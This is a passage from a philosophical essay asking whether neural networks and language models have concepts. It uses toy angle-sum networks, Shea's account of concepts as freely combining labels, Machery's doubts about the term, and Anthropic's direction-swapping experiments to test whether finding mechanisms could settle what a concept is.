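The network correctly gives 180 degrees for a triangle and 360 for a square. But its one mechanism is active on every polygon, and no linear readout of $h$ is 1 for triangles and 0 for all other polygons. So the network gets the right answer for triangles without any state that stands for triangles in particular, rather like the chess computer with its queen. An ability theorist could say it has part of the concept of a triangle. On the representational view it has no part of that concept, though it may well represent the number of angles. It also has no triangle feature by Sharkey's definition.

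| Case | Readable direction | State that the network uses | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer disconnected | Has TRIANGLE | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| First neuron rescaled | Has a different concept | Has the same concept | Has the same concept |
| Angle sums only | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has part of it |
| Angle and side networks | Share a concept | Have different concepts, if the criterion matters | Share a concept |

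The last row also counts against the idea that a concept is a direction, but for a different reason than the second row. The angle and side networks have identical hidden activations for every possible polygon, so their directions are identical too. Only the incoming weights, together with what the inputs stand for, give us reason to say that one network has TRIANGLE and the other TRILATERAL.

### Labels that combine freely

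Nicholas Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) gives an account of concepts that sets more specific conditions for a network to meet. According to Heemskerk and Piccinini's *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Shea holds that people think partly in a language-like way, by attaching predicates to subjects, and partly by running simulations that draw on the senses and movement. On his account, concepts are temporary labels in working memory that connect these two kinds of thinking. They combine into thoughts, and each gives access to stored information that a simulation can use.

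The two kinds of thinking combine their parts differently. On a map, closely spaced contour lines represent a steep slope, so the mapmaker can't also use their spacing to show the colour of the ground. Shea calls this structural representation, because a relation between parts of the map stands for a relation between parts of the land. But one can attach "is round" to any subject, so Shea thinks that attaching a predicate to a subject is not structural representation. He argues that if the attachment stood for a relation between an orange and its roundness, one would apparently need a second relation to connect the orange, the roundness and the first relation, and so on without end.

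Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that this is a puzzle about objects and properties, not about mental representation. The thought that the orange is round is true if the orange has that property, which is already a match between two structures. They see the difference as one of degree, in how permissive a relation is. Almost anything can be above something else, fewer things can be inside each other, and the relation between subject and predicate is among the most permissive. They suggest that concepts work as hubs that compress a detailed simulation into something close to a word and expand a word into a simulation. Shea denies that a concept has to be a compressed version of the information it leads to.

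By either standard, the value $t$ in the angle network is a poor candidate for a concept, because it leads to one piece of information and combines with nothing. The directions that Anthropic's researchers swapped in Claude are better candidates. The "France" direction affected answers to several kinds of question, as expected if a single label gave access to many facts. The "Spanish" direction didn't affect how the model continued a text. This also fits Shea's account, in which labels work alongside specialised processes that don't need them. However, the swaps didn't test the more demanding half of the account, that these states combine freely with any other.

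Shea's account doesn't clearly make either computation or representation more fundamental. A label has to be a state the system can hold in memory, but that state is a concept only because the system can combine it with others and use it to retrieve information.

### One kind of thing or several?

All of this assumes that the word "concept" refers to a single kind of thing, which Edouard Machery doubts. Psychologists have proposed that a concept is a prototype (a summary of typical features), a set of remembered examples, or a small theory about what explains a category. Machery argues that people have all three, that the three have little in common, and that psychologists would do better to drop the word.

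The first two can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose the members of category A measure 1, 2 and 9, with an average of 4, and those of B measure 5 and 6, with an average of 5.5. A new item that measures 4.6 is closer to the average of A, but the most similar remembered example is 5, which belongs to B. If a network contained both procedures, it would have no single mechanism that detects members of A. Someone who identifies concepts with mechanisms would have to say that the network has two concepts of A, or none.

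*Theoretical indispensability of concepts*, a reply to Machery, argues that he needs the general notion of a concept, which he wants to abolish. He defines concepts by their involvement in "higher" cognitive capacities, but the natural explanation of what makes a capacity higher is that it involves concepts. Without the general notion, we also couldn't say why prototypes and the other kinds of concept belong in the same discussion. This argument supports accepting several kinds of concept rather than just one.

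After his work on Church encoding, Piantadosi offered a more unified picture. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), he and several colleagues argued that vectors can do most of the jobs psychologists have assigned to concepts, including measuring similarity, sorting things into categories and building structured thoughts. Both procedures in the example above could run on vectors. But the proposal is about the format of the vehicles, and different vectors can play the same role, as the rescaled triangle network shows. On the conceptual role theory that Piantadosi defended earlier, a vector would be the concept of a triangle only because of what other processes do with it. The two proposals are therefore compatible, and the newer one doesn't imply that a concept is just a direction.

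### Do language models have concepts?

Williams and colleagues separate two questions that people conflate when they talk about "features". One is about content, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about things in the world or only how words are distributed in text. The other is about vehicles, such as whether the model uses single neurons or directions to represent an object, and how it combines them to represent a fact. Finding a "dog" direction answers part of the second question but leaves open whether the direction stands for dogs, the word "dog", or a pattern in which that word occurs.

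The answer to whether such a model has DOG therefore depends on the account as well as the evidence:

- If a concept is an ability to sort and to infer, a model trained only on text may have much of the inferential half but can't pick out dogs by sight. A model that also processes images may be able to do both.
- If content depends on reference, we need to know whether the model's states are connected with dogs in the right way, and whether a connection through other people's writing is enough.
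- If a concept is a label that combines freely, we need to test whether the same state occurs in thoughts about dogs of every kind, and whether the model can attach any predicate to it.

Interpretability is most useful for the last of these. It can also help with the first, by showing whether a model's correct answers come from a general procedure or from many separate ones. Interpretability alone can't settle whether a connection through text is enough for reference, because that depends on what reference is.

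### What a discovery about mechanisms would settle

Suppose researchers decomposed a model's parameters and found every mechanism that detects triangles or uses the result. Sharkey's remark suggests that this would support a computational account of concepts, but the other accounts are also compatible with the discovery. Peacocke grants that some internal state involving a mental representation must realise a thinker's possession of a concept, but denies that the concept is that state. Dummett could say that the mechanisms give the model its ability. Fodor could say that they explain how the symbol TRIANGLE becomes active when a triangle is present, but that the symbol's content comes from its link to triangles.

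The conclusion that concepts themselves are computational needs a further premise, such as that a concept is whatever plays a certain role in processing. There may be good reasons to accept this premise, but the decomposition doesn't provide them. The angle and rescaled networks would have the same concept if the premise were true and different concepts if concepts were directions, and we could know everything about their weights without knowing which view is correct.

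Sharkey also moves too quickly from features to concepts. On his definition, having three angles could be a feature. But that is a property of triangles, not of the network, and it would exist even if nobody had ever thought about it. A concept is a way of thinking about the property, or a state that represents it. So even if mechanisms determine which properties count as a network's features, they may not determine what a concept is.

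Findings about mechanisms could still weaken some of the arguments for these accounts. Fodor thinks that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that only thoughts with reusable parts could explain this. His argument would lose much of its force if researchers found a model that handled such pairs as reliably as people do but had no reusable state for John anywhere in its processing. A system could then be systematic without the representations he thought were necessary, although people might still have them.
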